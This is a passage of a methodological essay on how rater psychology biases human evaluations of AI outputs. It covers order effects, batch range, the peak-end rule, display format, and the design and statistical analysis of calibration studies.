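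Workers who heard the clips in their original order gave ratings closer to the speakers' own than workers who heard them in random order. For recordings made outside the exam period, the average gap was 1.67 points for excitement and 1.12 for positivity in the original order, compared with 1.82 and 1.20 in random order. But the workers who heard the original order agreed less with each other. An evaluator who chose an order based only on agreement would have chosen the random one, with ratings further from the speakers' own.

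The comparison is somewhat biased towards the original order, because the speakers rated whole answers and only the workers in that condition heard whole answers in sequence. The result is still relevant to conversations, where a reply may make sense only after the previous one, so a rater should read a chatbot's replies in order. She can read unrelated outputs, such as separate poems, in any order.

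### The range of outputs in the batch

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by comparing it with the other items in its context in two ways. One is its position between the lowest and the highest item, and the other is its rank. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies the theory to students' satisfaction with their education. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* cites support for it from ratings of sweet drinks, tips, wages and personalities. In symbols:

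judgement = w × range value + (1 − w) × rank value

range value = (quality − lowest quality) / (highest quality − lowest quality)

rank value = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

The lowest item has rank 1, and tied items share their average rank. The weight w, from 0 to 1, determines how much the range counts. The judgement also runs from 0 to 1, and the rater converts it to the scale on the page.

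Suppose the range and the rank count equally, so w is 0.5. Batch A's qualities, in order, are 1, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Batch C is a weaker batch with qualities of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 7. Both contain an output of quality 5:

| | In batch A | In batch C |
|---|---|---|
| Range value | (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.667 | (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.667 |
| Rank value | (3 − 1) / 9 = 0.222 | (9 − 1) / 9 = 0.889 |
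| Judgement | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Score from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

The same output would score two points higher in the weaker batch. The best and worst outputs are equally good in both batches, so the whole difference comes from the output's rank. If only the range counted, the output would score 5.0 in both.

The theory also implies that batches will look more alike than they are if a rater judges each output only against others in its batch. The average rank value is 0.5 in any batch, however good its outputs are. With equal weights, the average rating would be 4.65 in batch A and 3.70 in batch C, a gap half as large as the one between their true means of 5.3 and 3.4. The formula is undefined for batch B, where every output has a quality of 5 and the range is zero. A rater would need a standard from outside that batch to judge it.

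The equal weights are only an illustration, and real raters bring expectations from outside the batch. Context can have a strong effect, as research on generated speech shows. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a test in which listeners had rated recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesis systems, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then had new listeners rate recordings from only the best half of the sources, the best quarter and so on, down to the best 11, five of which were human speakers.

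In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from these 11 sources. Listeners who heard only these sources gave many 1s, and the source that came last scored 1.28 points lower than it had originally. That fall is not typical, because it was the largest in the test and the source's original score may have been unreliable. Listeners still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality while spreading their ratings over the whole scale.

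The narrower test was better at telling good systems apart. The original ratings showed a statistically significant difference in only 2 of the 55 pairs among the 11 sources, but the new ratings did so in 25. Cooper and Yamagishi therefore recommend a narrow range of quality for comparing close competitors, but warn that it can also make a small difference look large.

Scores can shift with the rest of the batch even when every batch includes the same few reference items. Cooper and Yamagishi describe an experiment in which listeners always heard the same reference recordings, but scores still changed depending on whether the other recordings were mostly good or mostly poor. Range-frequency theory predicts this because the reference items fix the ends of the range but not the ranks of the items in between.

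Scores from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Tacotron 2, a speech synthesis system, averaged 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the listeners, sentences and training data also differed, but comparison with better systems may explain part of the fall. A developer who compares this year's item ratings with last year's could conclude that an unchanged model has become worse.

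Labels such as "pass" and "fail" may shift too. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports that people moved the boundary between colour categories when the experimenters changed how often blue items appeared. If raters do the same with model outputs, they may start to fail borderline answers as clear failures become rare. The failure rate would then understate how much the model had improved.

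### Showing outputs separately or together

Context can also make ratings more accurate. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had online workers rate short stories from 1 to 5. People and GPT-2, an early language model, had each written stories from the same 200 prompts. Some workers rated only human stories, some only GPT-2's, and others one of each side by side. English teachers rated all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. Neither the teachers nor the workers who saw only GPT-2's stories knew that a machine had written them.

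The table shows how much higher the human stories' average rating was than GPT-2's. The first column gives a range because three groups of workers rated the human stories on different days.

| Quality | Workers, separately | Workers, side by side | Teachers, separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| Coherence | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
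| Likability | −0.05 to 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Workers who each saw only one kind of story gave the two kinds similar scores. The groups that saw both kinds side by side scored GPT-2 clearly lower on everything except grammar, and the teachers did not rate its grammar lower either. If the teachers' ratings are a reasonable standard, the side-by-side display made the workers' ratings more accurate without exaggerating the differences.

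Karpinska and colleagues suggest that workers who see only incoherent stories become more generous, which range-frequency theory also predicts. If a rater judged batches A and C as one set of 20 outputs, with range and rank still counting equally, the batches would average about 5.1 and 3.2. This would restore the true gap of 1.9 points, because outputs of the same quality would now get the same score.

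The side-by-side display may also have helped inattentive workers. Across the experiments, Karpinska and colleagues found that about 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each task. Someone who skims two stories may notice that only one follows the prompt, even if she would have missed the problem when reading the other story alone. The teachers didn't need this help, but they said that seeing both kinds of story together would have made it easier to settle on a standard.

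GPT-2 is far behind current models, and its stories often strayed from the prompt early on. The experiment therefore shows that raters who see outputs side by side can notice a large difference that they miss when rating them separately. It doesn't show how well the method works when two models are nearly equal.

Joint display works well for choosing between models, because raters see both models' outputs in the same context. But a model's scores then depend on what its outputs are shown with. GPT-2's stories averaged 3.44 for relevance when workers saw only those stories, and 2.70 when they also saw human-written ones. A developer who wants to track a model over several months should therefore show the same reference outputs beside it every time.

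Separate display better predicts how satisfied users will be when they will see only one model's outputs. It also suits deciding whether a batch meets a fixed standard, but only if raters have learned that standard beforehand. The teachers told the human and GPT-2 stories apart in separate sessions, but they had marking experience and had rated 200 human stories first, while most of the online workers rated only one or two stories.

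### Choosing the order and preparing the raters

When outputs are independent, software should give each rater a separate random order. Mathur and colleagues recommend this because the influence of the previous item then varies between raters and tends to average out. With three raters, much of that noise will remain, so an analyst may also want to correct for position statistically. The order of the batches should be randomised too, or raters will always be more tired when they rate the second model.

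Randomising the order doesn't change the range of outputs a rater sees, because every rater still sees the same ten. An evaluator who needs item ratings that are comparable between models can mix both models' outputs in one random sequence. Raters then don't see either batch as a whole, so a different group has to give the overall ratings.

Practice items let raters learn the scale before their scores count. They should range from very poor to excellent, because a practice set with only excellent outputs would make the real ones look worse. They should also be the same for every model. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' experiment said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, which suggests two or three practice items are too few for stories.

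A short practice round slightly improved accuracy in a related task. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked online workers to tell human texts from GPT-3's. Without training, workers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Accuracy rose to 55% after three practice texts with correct answers and explanations, 53% after practice with pairs of texts, and 52% after written instructions. Only the rise to 55% was statistically significant, and it was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Agreement between workers remained low, and the groups that agreed more were not more accurate.

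Practice items also reduce the influence of the batch but don't remove it. Suppose raters start with four practice outputs of quality 1, 3, 5 and 7, and these count as much as the real ones in range-frequency theory. With equal weights for range and rank, the output of quality 5 would score 4.0 in batch A and 5.4 in batch C. The difference would fall from 2.0 points to 1.4, which is still far larger than the effect of the previous item in the translation ratings.

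The page should also hide earlier scores, including the model's previous average, other raters' scores and the rater's own. A slider that starts in the middle displays a value too, so it is safer to leave the scale blank until the rater clicks on it. Even when scores are hidden, a rater probably remembers the one she gave the previous output a minute ago. By contrast, in Gailit and colleagues' study, two annotators who rated some texts again after four months recognised a few of them but did not remember their scores.

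A rater who can't see her earlier scores can't check whether she has treated similar outputs alike. She also scores the first outputs before she knows what the rest are like. One compromise is to hide her scores until she has rated the last output and then let her revise them all once. The software should save both versions. The revised scores may be more consistent with each other, but they will depend even more on the range of outputs in the batch.

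## Asking for one rating at the end of a sequence

A rater who has read a forty-message conversation, or ten long transcripts in a row, often can't see the beginning by the time she reaches the end. If she then has to give one overall rating, she must rely on memory. Psychologists have studied such judgements mainly with pain, films and moods. Their best-known finding is that the most intense moment and the last one predict the judgement well.

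### The peak-end rule

The peak-end rule estimates the overall rating of a remembered experience from two of its moments:

overall rating = (peak + end) / 2

The peak is the rating of the most intense moment, and the end is the rating of the last moment. In the weighted average, each would have half the weight. Duration neglect is the related finding that the length of an experience hardly affects how people judge it afterwards.

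In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested both ideas with cold water. In a short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the long one, even though it added half a minute of discomfort.

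The choices depended on whether the ending had felt milder. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell during the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choice.

Kahneman and a colleague had earlier asked people to judge someone else's experience, which is closer to what a rater does. Participants read series of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only added five more minutes of discomfort. The peak-end rule gives 6 for the first and 8 for the second. Across all the series, an equal mix of peak and end explained 94% of the variation in judgements, and duration explained only 3% more.

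These results show that people don't add up discomfort, but they don't show that people ignore everything except the peak and the end. The mean also fell, from 5 for 2-5-8 to 4.75 for 2-5-8-4, and the water in the long trial was warmer on average, so someone who averaged their discomfort would also have preferred the longer experience. Kahneman and colleagues also doubted that only the peak and the end mattered. They cited evidence that the speed of an improvement or decline affects judgements, and suspected that the first moments sometimes dominate.

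*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and confirmed that the rule predicts well, with an average correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end score and the overall judgement. The first and the least intense episodes had weaker effects, and duration had almost none. But the mean of all the episodes predicted the judgement about as well.

### Search sessions and conversations

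A search session resembles a conversation with a chatbot, because the user asks for something, looks at the result and tries again. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) describes a laboratory study of people working on complex search tasks. The researchers used hierarchical linear models, which can separate differences between queries from differences between sessions. Satisfaction with a session was most closely related to its last query, and satisfaction with a single query also depended on the other queries in the session.

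People tend to stop searching when they have found what they need or given up, so the last query often determines whether the session succeeded. Its importance may therefore have little to do with memory. Similarly, a programmer whose chatbot fixes a bug on the fourth attempt may reasonably be satisfied with the conversation, despite three failures. The last of ten unrelated poems has no such role, so an evaluator shouldn't expect it to count as much.

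The course of a session can affect its rating, as well as how it ends. *Investigating Reference Dependence Effects on User Search Interaction and Satisfaction* (2020) builds on the finding that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than in absolute terms, and reports that searchers' satisfaction was related to such gains and losses. A reply that deserves a 5 is a gain for someone who has been getting 3s and a loss for someone who has been getting 7s. If a user prefers a conversation whose replies go 3, 4, 5 to one whose replies go 5, 4, 3, she could be responding to the better last reply or to the improvement.

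Outside raters seem to rely heavily on the average. In *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction*, Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015) had online workers rate 476 sessions from Bing's search logs. Three workers rated each session from 1 to 5 and the results of each query from 0 to 2. Workers had to open every results page, and every page the searcher had clicked on, before submitting their ratings.

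The mean rating of a session's queries correlated with the session's rating at 0.77, while the sum correlated at only 0.27. Sessions with more queries scored slightly lower. A measure that gave later queries less weight did nearly as well as one with equal weights, at 0.75, which would be surprising if the last query had dominated the workers' judgements. However, Jiang and colleagues did not test a measure that gave the last query extra weight. The same workers gave both kinds of rating, so a generous worker would have raised both, which may have inflated the correlation.

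The two studies suggest that the end of a sequence may matter more to the person who had the need than to a rater who reads the record afterwards. But they differ in too many other ways to establish this, and few other studies are available to settle it. *Search under Uncertainty* (Liu and Azzopardi, 2024) includes a table of research on cognitive biases in search, which lists nine papers on order effects but only one on the peak-end rule.

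### Why the mean is hard to beat

The peak and the end count toward the mean, and a model whose outputs are mostly good will usually have a good last output too. The rating of the last output can therefore correlate with the overall rating even if the rater weighted every output equally. To test whether the peak and the end have extra influence, an analyst has to check whether adding them improves a prediction of the overall rating that already uses the mean.

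In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) asked 1,889 people to report how happy they were several times a day for four weeks, and then to rate their happiness in general. They also asked some participants one of two more specific questions, assigned at random. The peak was a person's happiest report, and the end was the last one.

| Final question | People | Variation explained by the mean | By the mean, peak and end |
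|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 1,889 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | 411 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Average of their own reports | 374 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

The peak and the end had real but small effects on happiness in general. In a prediction that also included the mean, they had standardised weights of about 0.13 each, and the mean had 0.52. By themselves, the peak and the end had correlations of 0.48 and 0.51 with happiness in general, but these overstate the support for the peak-end rule because each also had a correlation of about 0.6 with the mean.

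When participants estimated the average of their reports, neither the peak nor the end had a detectable effect, but that group was much smaller, so a small effect could have gone undetected. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative because participants were randomly assigned to the questions. Asking explicitly for the average brought people's answers much closer to the actual mean of their reports, which supports asking about average quality in the rewritten questionnaire.

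Even with the explicit question, people's happiest week influenced their estimate beyond its contribution to the mean. They also overestimated their average happiness by about a third of a standard deviation, no less than the group that answered the other specific question. Overall ratings can therefore follow the mean closely from batch to batch and still all be too high.

### Ten ways of combining a day

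Researchers can also calculate a score under each rule and see which score best matches a separate judgement. Guo, Schwanen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Rules for Aggregating Satisfaction with Activity-travel Episodes*, did this for ten rules. They asked 117 residents of Beijing how satisfied they were with each activity and trip on two days, which gave 225 usable days. They then compared the daily scores with the residents' satisfaction with life. Eight of the rules show the pattern:

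| Score for the day | Variation in life satisfaction explained |
|---|---|
| Mean of all episodes | 17.3% |
| Mean weighted by duration | 16.5% |
| Mean of the worst and last episodes | 12.5% |
| Mean of the best and last episodes | 12.3% |
| Mean of the first and last episodes | 11.9% |
| Last episode only | 9.8% |
| Mean of the peak and last episodes | 8.2% |
| Peak episode only | 3.3% |

Guo and colleagues defined the peak as the episode furthest from the day's mean in either direction. The peak could be a terrible commute one day and a wonderful dinner another, which may explain why a score based on it did worse than scores that always used the best episode or always used the worst.

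The mean predicted life satisfaction best in this comparison, but the result is weak evidence of how someone would rate yesterday as a whole. Life satisfaction is not a rating of the day. A mean of many episodes also contains less chance variation than a single episode or a mean of two, so it should better predict almost anything stable about a person.

Which score matches life satisfaction better also depends on how the match is measured. The mean of the worst and last episodes differed from life satisfaction by 0.79 points on average, slightly less than the 0.82 points for the mean of all episodes. But the mean of all episodes was better at showing which people were more satisfied. An evaluator who only wants to rank models needs a score that orders them correctly, but one who applies a fixed pass mark also needs the score to be close to the actual answers.

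*How does travel satisfaction sum up?* (Abenoza, Cats and Susilo, 2018) compared passengers' ratings of whole trips with their ratings of each leg, such as a walk, a bus ride or a train ride. Averaging all the legs generally predicted the whole-trip rating better than using only one or two. The best predictor weighted each leg by how long it had seemed to last, and there was no sign that the last or most exceptional leg counted extra. The sample was modest, and the researchers called for a larger one. They also cite experiments by Tully and Meyvis that found no end effect with sounds or an obstacle race.

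Weighting the legs of a trip by duration is compatible with duration neglect. A long leg can count for more than a short one within a trip even if people rate long trips no differently from short ones. Similarly, a rater who reads one long transcript and nine short ones might give the long one more weight in her overall rating just because she spent more time on it.

### Batch A with its failure last or third

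Suppose a rater reads batch A's outputs one at a time, and their scores, in order, are 6, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 7, 1. Let the peak be the output furthest from 4, the midpoint of the scale. The 7 and the 1 tie, because both are 3 points away. The failure, scored 1, is the better choice of peak because it is further from the batch's mean. It is then both the peak and the end, so the peak-end rule gives (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.

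If the failure moves to third place and the other outputs keep their order, the 7 comes last and the rule gives (1 + 7) / 2 = 4. If the 7 counts as the peak instead, the rule gives 4 with the failure last and 7 with the failure third. How the tie is settled therefore changes the score a great deal, but moving the failure adds 3 points either way. The mean is 5.3 in every case.

A rater is unlikely to give a 1 to a batch with nine good outputs. A more realistic model mixes the two rules, with λ as the share of the rating that comes from the peak and the end:

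overall rating = (1 − λ) × mean + λ × (peak + end) / 2

With the failure as the peak, batch A's ratings are:

| λ | Failure last | Failure third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean only) | 5.30 | 5.30 |
| 0.1 | 4.87 | 5.17 |
| 0.2 | 4.44 | 5.04 |
| 0.3 | 4.01 | 4.91 |
| 1 (peak-end rule only) | 1.00 | 4.00 |

Batch B still scores 5.0. Batch A beats it when λ is below 7% and loses when λ is above 23%, wherever the failure is. Between those values, A wins if the failure comes third and loses if it comes last. So even if the influence of the peak and the end is too small to notice in most correlations, the order of the outputs could determine which model wins.

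### Separating the two rules

An evaluator can test for an end effect by showing the same outputs to two groups in different orders. One group reads batch A with the failure last. The other reads it with the failure and the third output, a 5, swapped. The mean is the same in both orders, so a rater who averages should give the same rating. The peak-end rule predicts a rating of 1 for the first order and 3 for the second.

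To test the influence of the peak, the evaluator needs two sequences with the same mean and ending but different extremes, because reordering a sequence doesn't change its most extreme output. For example, outputs of quality 6, 1, 5, 6, 5 and 6, 3, 3, 6, 5 both average 4.6 and end on a 5. The peak-end rule gives 3 for the first sequence and 5.5 for the second.

In a version of the discomfort series, averaging and the peak-end rule can predict opposite changes in the rating. Suppose one group reads outputs of quality 6, 6, 1 and another reads 6, 6, 1, 4. The extra output lowers the mean from 4.33 to 4.25 but raises the peak-end score from 1 to 2.5. If the longer sequence gets a clearly higher rating, averaging can't explain it. The improvement from 1 to 4 might explain it, though, so this test works best together with the other two.

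The item ratings that define these sequences should come from a separate group. People who have just scored each output may try to match their overall rating to those scores, which would make them seem to rely on averaging more than they do.

An evaluator can't rearrange the replies in a conversation this way, but she can place the same factual error in an early reply for one group of raters and in the last reply for the other, and make sure no later message refers to it. In the 3,000-message logs of a real product, where she can't control the order, she can follow Scharbert and colleagues and test whether the peak and the end help predict the overall rating beyond what the mean predicts.

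### Rating during the sequence, at the end or from memory

Ratings during the sequence give the evaluator a score for every output. They suit a run of separate transcripts, although each score may depend partly on the one before. They are less suitable for live conversations, since a person who has to score every reply may stop talking to the chatbot normally. Scoring each moment might also draw attention to the worst and last ones. But when Kahneman and colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without ratings along the way, 24 of 37 people still chose the long trial, so the ratings did not produce that preference.

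If the evaluator wants a single judgement of the mean, it is better to ask for it at the end, with all the outputs visible. The rater can then check whether the failure she remembers was one of two or one of ten. This works for captions and short answers, but few people will reread ten long transcripts. Instead, a rater could write a one-line note after each transcript and see all ten notes when she gives her rating. The notes will probably mention whatever stood out, so they help her remember the ordinary transcripts only if she has to write one for every transcript.

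A rating from memory is the right choice when the evaluator wants to predict what users will do next. Students in the cold-water experiment almost always chose to repeat the trial they remembered as easier, even though it contained more discomfort. Someone deciding whether to keep paying for a chatbot also relies on what she remembers, so any extra weight she gives the worst and last replies is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The user herself should give the rating, at about the time she would make that decision. If outside raters instead judge unrelated outputs from memory, giving each rater a separate random order keeps a model from losing because its one failure always came last.

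## Measuring and correcting the bias in a rating study

An evaluator can run a calibration experiment before the main study to measure how much weight her raters give to the best and worst outputs in a batch. One group of raters scores single outputs. She uses these scores to build batches with known mean, best and worst scores, and other raters then give each batch an overall rating. The overall rating is meant to reflect the mean, so any influence the best or worst output has beyond its contribution to the mean counts as bias.

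### Building the batches

Several people need to score each output, because extreme scores are partly luck. Suppose the outputs' true quality averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a single rating adds error with a standard deviation of 1.2. An output with an average score of 2 then has an expected quality of about 3.0 if three raters scored it, and about 2.4 if ten did. If the evaluator picks the lowest-scoring outputs as her failures, many will be better than their scores, and batches that seemed to have equal average quality will not. A new group of raters should therefore score the chosen outputs again, and the analysis should use only the new scores.

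Unaltered batches of model outputs are unsuitable for separating the effect of the worst output from the effect of the mean, because weak models tend to score lower on both. Suppose every batch with a mean of 4.7 has a worst output of 3, every batch with a mean of 4.2 has a worst output of 1, and raters score the first kind 0.5 points higher. Raters might respond only to the mean, raising their score by 1 point for each point of it. They might also raise their score by 0.6 for each point of the mean and 0.1 for each point of the worst output, which would produce the same difference. Adding more raters can't separate these explanations if the mean and the worst output always change together.

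The evaluator has to break that link by combining every mean with every best and worst output:

| Mean | Worst | Best | The other eight outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 1 | 7 | one 4, seven 5s |
| 4.7 | 1 | 6 | eight 5s |
| 4.7 | 3 | 7 | three 4s, five 5s |
| 4.7 | 3 | 6 | two 4s, six 5s |
| 4.2 | 1 | 7 | six 4s, two 5s |
| 4.2 | 1 | 6 | five 4s, three 5s |
| 4.2 | 3 | 7 | eight 4s |
| 4.2 | 3 | 6 | seven 4s, one 5 |

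Among batches with the same mean, the worst output now varies independently of the best. To keep the mean the same, a batch with a worse failure has slightly better middle outputs. Real item ratings are averages with decimals, so the evaluator will have to accept batches that match these recipes only approximately. She also needs several batches for each row, made from different outputs. Five per row gives 40 batches and requires 400 outputs.

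### The conditions and the regression

Each rater in the second group sees batches in one of six conditions. A coloured border surrounds the best output or the worst output, or there is no border, and the question is either "What is the average quality of the ten outputs, counting each one equally?" or "How good is this batch?" Raters stay in one condition because someone who sees the border move from the best output to the worst may guess the purpose. With 40 raters per condition and eight batches per rater, one from each row, the study collects 1,920 overall ratings. If the software spreads the batches evenly, every batch gets eight ratings in every condition.

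The analyst then fits a regression:

overall rating = b₀ + b₁ × mean + b₂ × best + b₃ × worst + b₄ × wording + highlighting + interactions + rater effect + batch effect + noise

The first three slopes give the relative weights of the best and worst outputs. If the best output in a batch of ten has extra weight k and the worst has extra weight h, the weighted average gives b₁ = 10/(10 + k + h), b₂ = k/(10 + k + h) and b₃ = h/(10 + k + h). The extra weight of the worst output is therefore 10 × b₃/b₁. If the slope is 0.83 for the mean and 0.17 for the worst output, that extra weight is about 2, so the worst output counts about three times as much as an ordinary one. The ratio stays the same if the batch raters use a narrower part of the scale than the item raters did, because that shrinks all three slopes by the same factor. A negative b₃ would mean that raters give the worst output less weight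 than an ordinary one, as people did with outlying faces in some experiments.

A slope b₃ as small as 0.07 is enough to bring batch A down to a tie with batch B. Even tripling the weight of the worst output lowers the rating by only 0.33 points when that output drops from 3 to 1 and the mean stays the same.

The interactions show whether the wording or the border changes these weights. If "How good is this batch?" leads raters to look for failures, b₃ will be larger under that wording. The border could give an output extra weight, or raters could treat it as a warning sign. If it adds one unit of weight in a batch with a mean of 4.7, highlighting the worst output should lower the rating by 0.34 points when that output is a 1, but by only 0.15 when it is a 3. Equal drops in both cases would suggest that raters are responding to the border itself.

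### An invented pilot study

In this invented example, two groups of 40 raters judge the same batch on a scale from 1 to 7, and each rater judges it once. The batch contains one output that scores 1 and one that scores 7. Raters who see the worst output highlighted give the batch an average rating of 4.6, and those who see the best output highlighted give it 5.2. The standard deviation is 1.2 in both groups.

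- The difference is 5.2 − 4.6 = 0.6 points.
- Its standard error is 1.2 × √(2/40) = 0.27.
- The 95% interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.27, or about 0.07 to 1.13.

Highlighting seems to matter, but the interval is too wide to estimate its effect precisely. If all ten outputs would otherwise count equally and the border adds the same weight to whichever output it surrounds, the 0.6 points imply that a highlighted output counts about 2.1 times as much as the others. The ends of the interval correspond to weights of 1.1, which would hardly affect a comparison of models, and 3.3, which would reverse the ranking of batches A and B.

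The pilot also can't show which border moved the ratings. Highlighting the failure might have lowered them, highlighting the best output might have raised them, or both effects might have occurred. Comparing each group with a third group that sees no border would distinguish these possibilities.

A difference of 0.3 points, the true gap between batches A and B, would need a much larger study. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of raters per group is:

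n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.3² ≈ 251

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of raters needed. The formula applies only when each rater gives one rating and the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about this batch alone.

### Why raters and batches both need random effects

Usually she wants to know how highlighting affects batches in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, draw the same distinction for automatic benchmarks. They separate a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different result.

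A random effect treats the raters or batches in the study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. The rater effect in the regression accounts for some raters being more generous than others. The batch effect accounts for some batches getting higher ratings than their means and extremes predict, perhaps because ten poems share an opening line. The analyst should also let the effect of highlighting vary between batches.

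For the pilot, suppose this effect varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error for batches in general is then √(0.27² + 0.5²) = 0.57, and the interval runs from −0.51 to 1.71. Adding raters can't bring the standard error below 0.5, because all the raters judge the same batch. If the 80 ratings came from 40 batches instead, the standard error would be about 0.28 and the interval would run from 0.05 to 1.15.

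An analysis that leaves out the variation between batches hides this problem. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) cites work showing that the false positive rate can rise towards 100% as such a study adds participants. The standard error keeps shrinking, so any peculiarity of the chosen batches eventually looks like a general effect. Analysing the data once by rater and once by batch only partly solves the problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, reports that this approach still produces too many false positives and that the analyst needs both random effects in one model.

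Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that standard power formulas don't cover studies that sample both people and materials. For reaction-time experiments, they recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 participants who each respond to 40 words. The calibration experiment has 320 per condition. Ratings behave differently from reaction times, so 1,600 isn't a requirement here, but the gap suggests that the interactions may be hard to detect.

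Simulation gives a better answer for a particular design. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) fits a regression to existing human ratings of generated text, letting both the average score and the difference between models vary across workers and items. It then uses the estimated variation to simulate new studies and counts how many yield a significant effect in the right direction. An evaluator can do the same with pilot data, once the pilot includes several batches.

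### More raters do not remove a bias they share

If every rater gives batch A's failure triple weight, their average will approach 4.58 as the panel grows, although the true mean is 5.3. The expected squared error of the average is:

(shared bias)² + (standard deviation)² / number of raters

Only the second term depends on the number of raters. With separate panels of ten raters for each batch and the same standard deviation of 1.2, A would still beat B in about 22% of studies. With 100 raters per panel, A would win in less than 1%, so a larger study would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

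Methods that reduce the number of labels needed don't correct a bias that raters share. In *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons*, Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues (2021) simulated workers who choose between pairs of outputs until one model is ahead with 99.9% confidence. When the models differed clearly, this took an average of 338 labels if one random worker judged each pair, and 866 if seven workers voted on each. These results are useful for dealing with noise, but the simulated workers judged every pair independently and tended to favour the better model. If a shared bias leads real workers to pick the worse model 55% of the time, the same stopping rule will declare the worse model the winner after about 1,400 labels.

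Agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared bias. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three people scored each aspect of code written by language models. The estimated variance between raters was only 0.0014, and the paper concludes that they were highly consistent. But raters who all overlooked the same kind of bug would produce an equally small variance. Repeating a study doesn't rule out a shared bias either. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) offers a framework for checking whether evaluations of generated text are reliable, with recommendations based on expert ratings of translations. A ranking based on a shared bias could easily pass such a check.

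Shared biases are more common in some tasks than in others. Vercammen, Marcoci and Burgman (2021), in *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets*, gave online workers reasoning problems and found systematic biases in the pooled answers less often than they had expected. Reasoning problems have correct answers that some workers can find, but an overall rating of a batch can't be checked against a correct answer unless the evaluator built the batch.

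### What each remedy assumes

The most direct remedy is to calculate the batch score from the item ratings, which fixes each item's weight in advance. This also requires less reading. If rating errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.2, five ratings of each of ten outputs estimate the batch's mean quality with a standard error of 0.17. The same precision would take 50 overall ratings, each from a rater who has read all ten outputs. The method assumes that the item ratings are sound, and raters need a separate question about repetition and other faults of the set as a whole.

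The regression is more useful for finding unusual batches than for correcting overall ratings. The correction requires the batch's best and worst item ratings, and an analyst who has all the item ratings can simply calculate their mean. When a batch's overall rating is far from what the regression predicts from its item ratings, the batch may have a fault that shows only when the items are seen together.

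Randomising the order averages out position effects only if there are enough raters, and chance can still give one model more than its share of severe raters. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn of this imbalance when *Pearmut*, a tool for evaluating translations, assigns each annotator random items from a common pool. A fixed schedule in which every rater judges the same number of batches from each model is safer, provided few raters drop out.

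Averaging over two wordings, like averaging "better" and "worse" answers, removes bias only if the wordings' biases cancel out. If both wordings draw attention to failures, the average will too. The difference between a rater's answers to the two wordings is still informative. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compared ways of predicting which language models would rate depression accurately. A model's agreement with itself across rewordings correlated with its accuracy at 0.71, while the consistency of its answers within one questionnaire had almost no correlation (0.02). The raters were models, so the finding is only a reason to test rewordings on people too.

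Reporting the share of failures and the worst output separately lets readers apply their own priorities. This requires the evaluator to define failure before seeing the results and to collect enough outputs. One failure in 10 outputs is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.3% to 45%, while 10 failures in 100 narrow that range to 5% to 18%. The evaluator should also report how many outputs were examined to find the worst one.

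### Correcting for what the rater had not yet seen

Sometimes the order is fixed, or only one person can rate the outputs. Someone who scores the first output of a batch doesn't know how good the rest will be, and Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, propose a way to correct for this afterwards. They assume that a rater compares each item only with the earlier ones:

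score of item t = r / (t + 1) + noise

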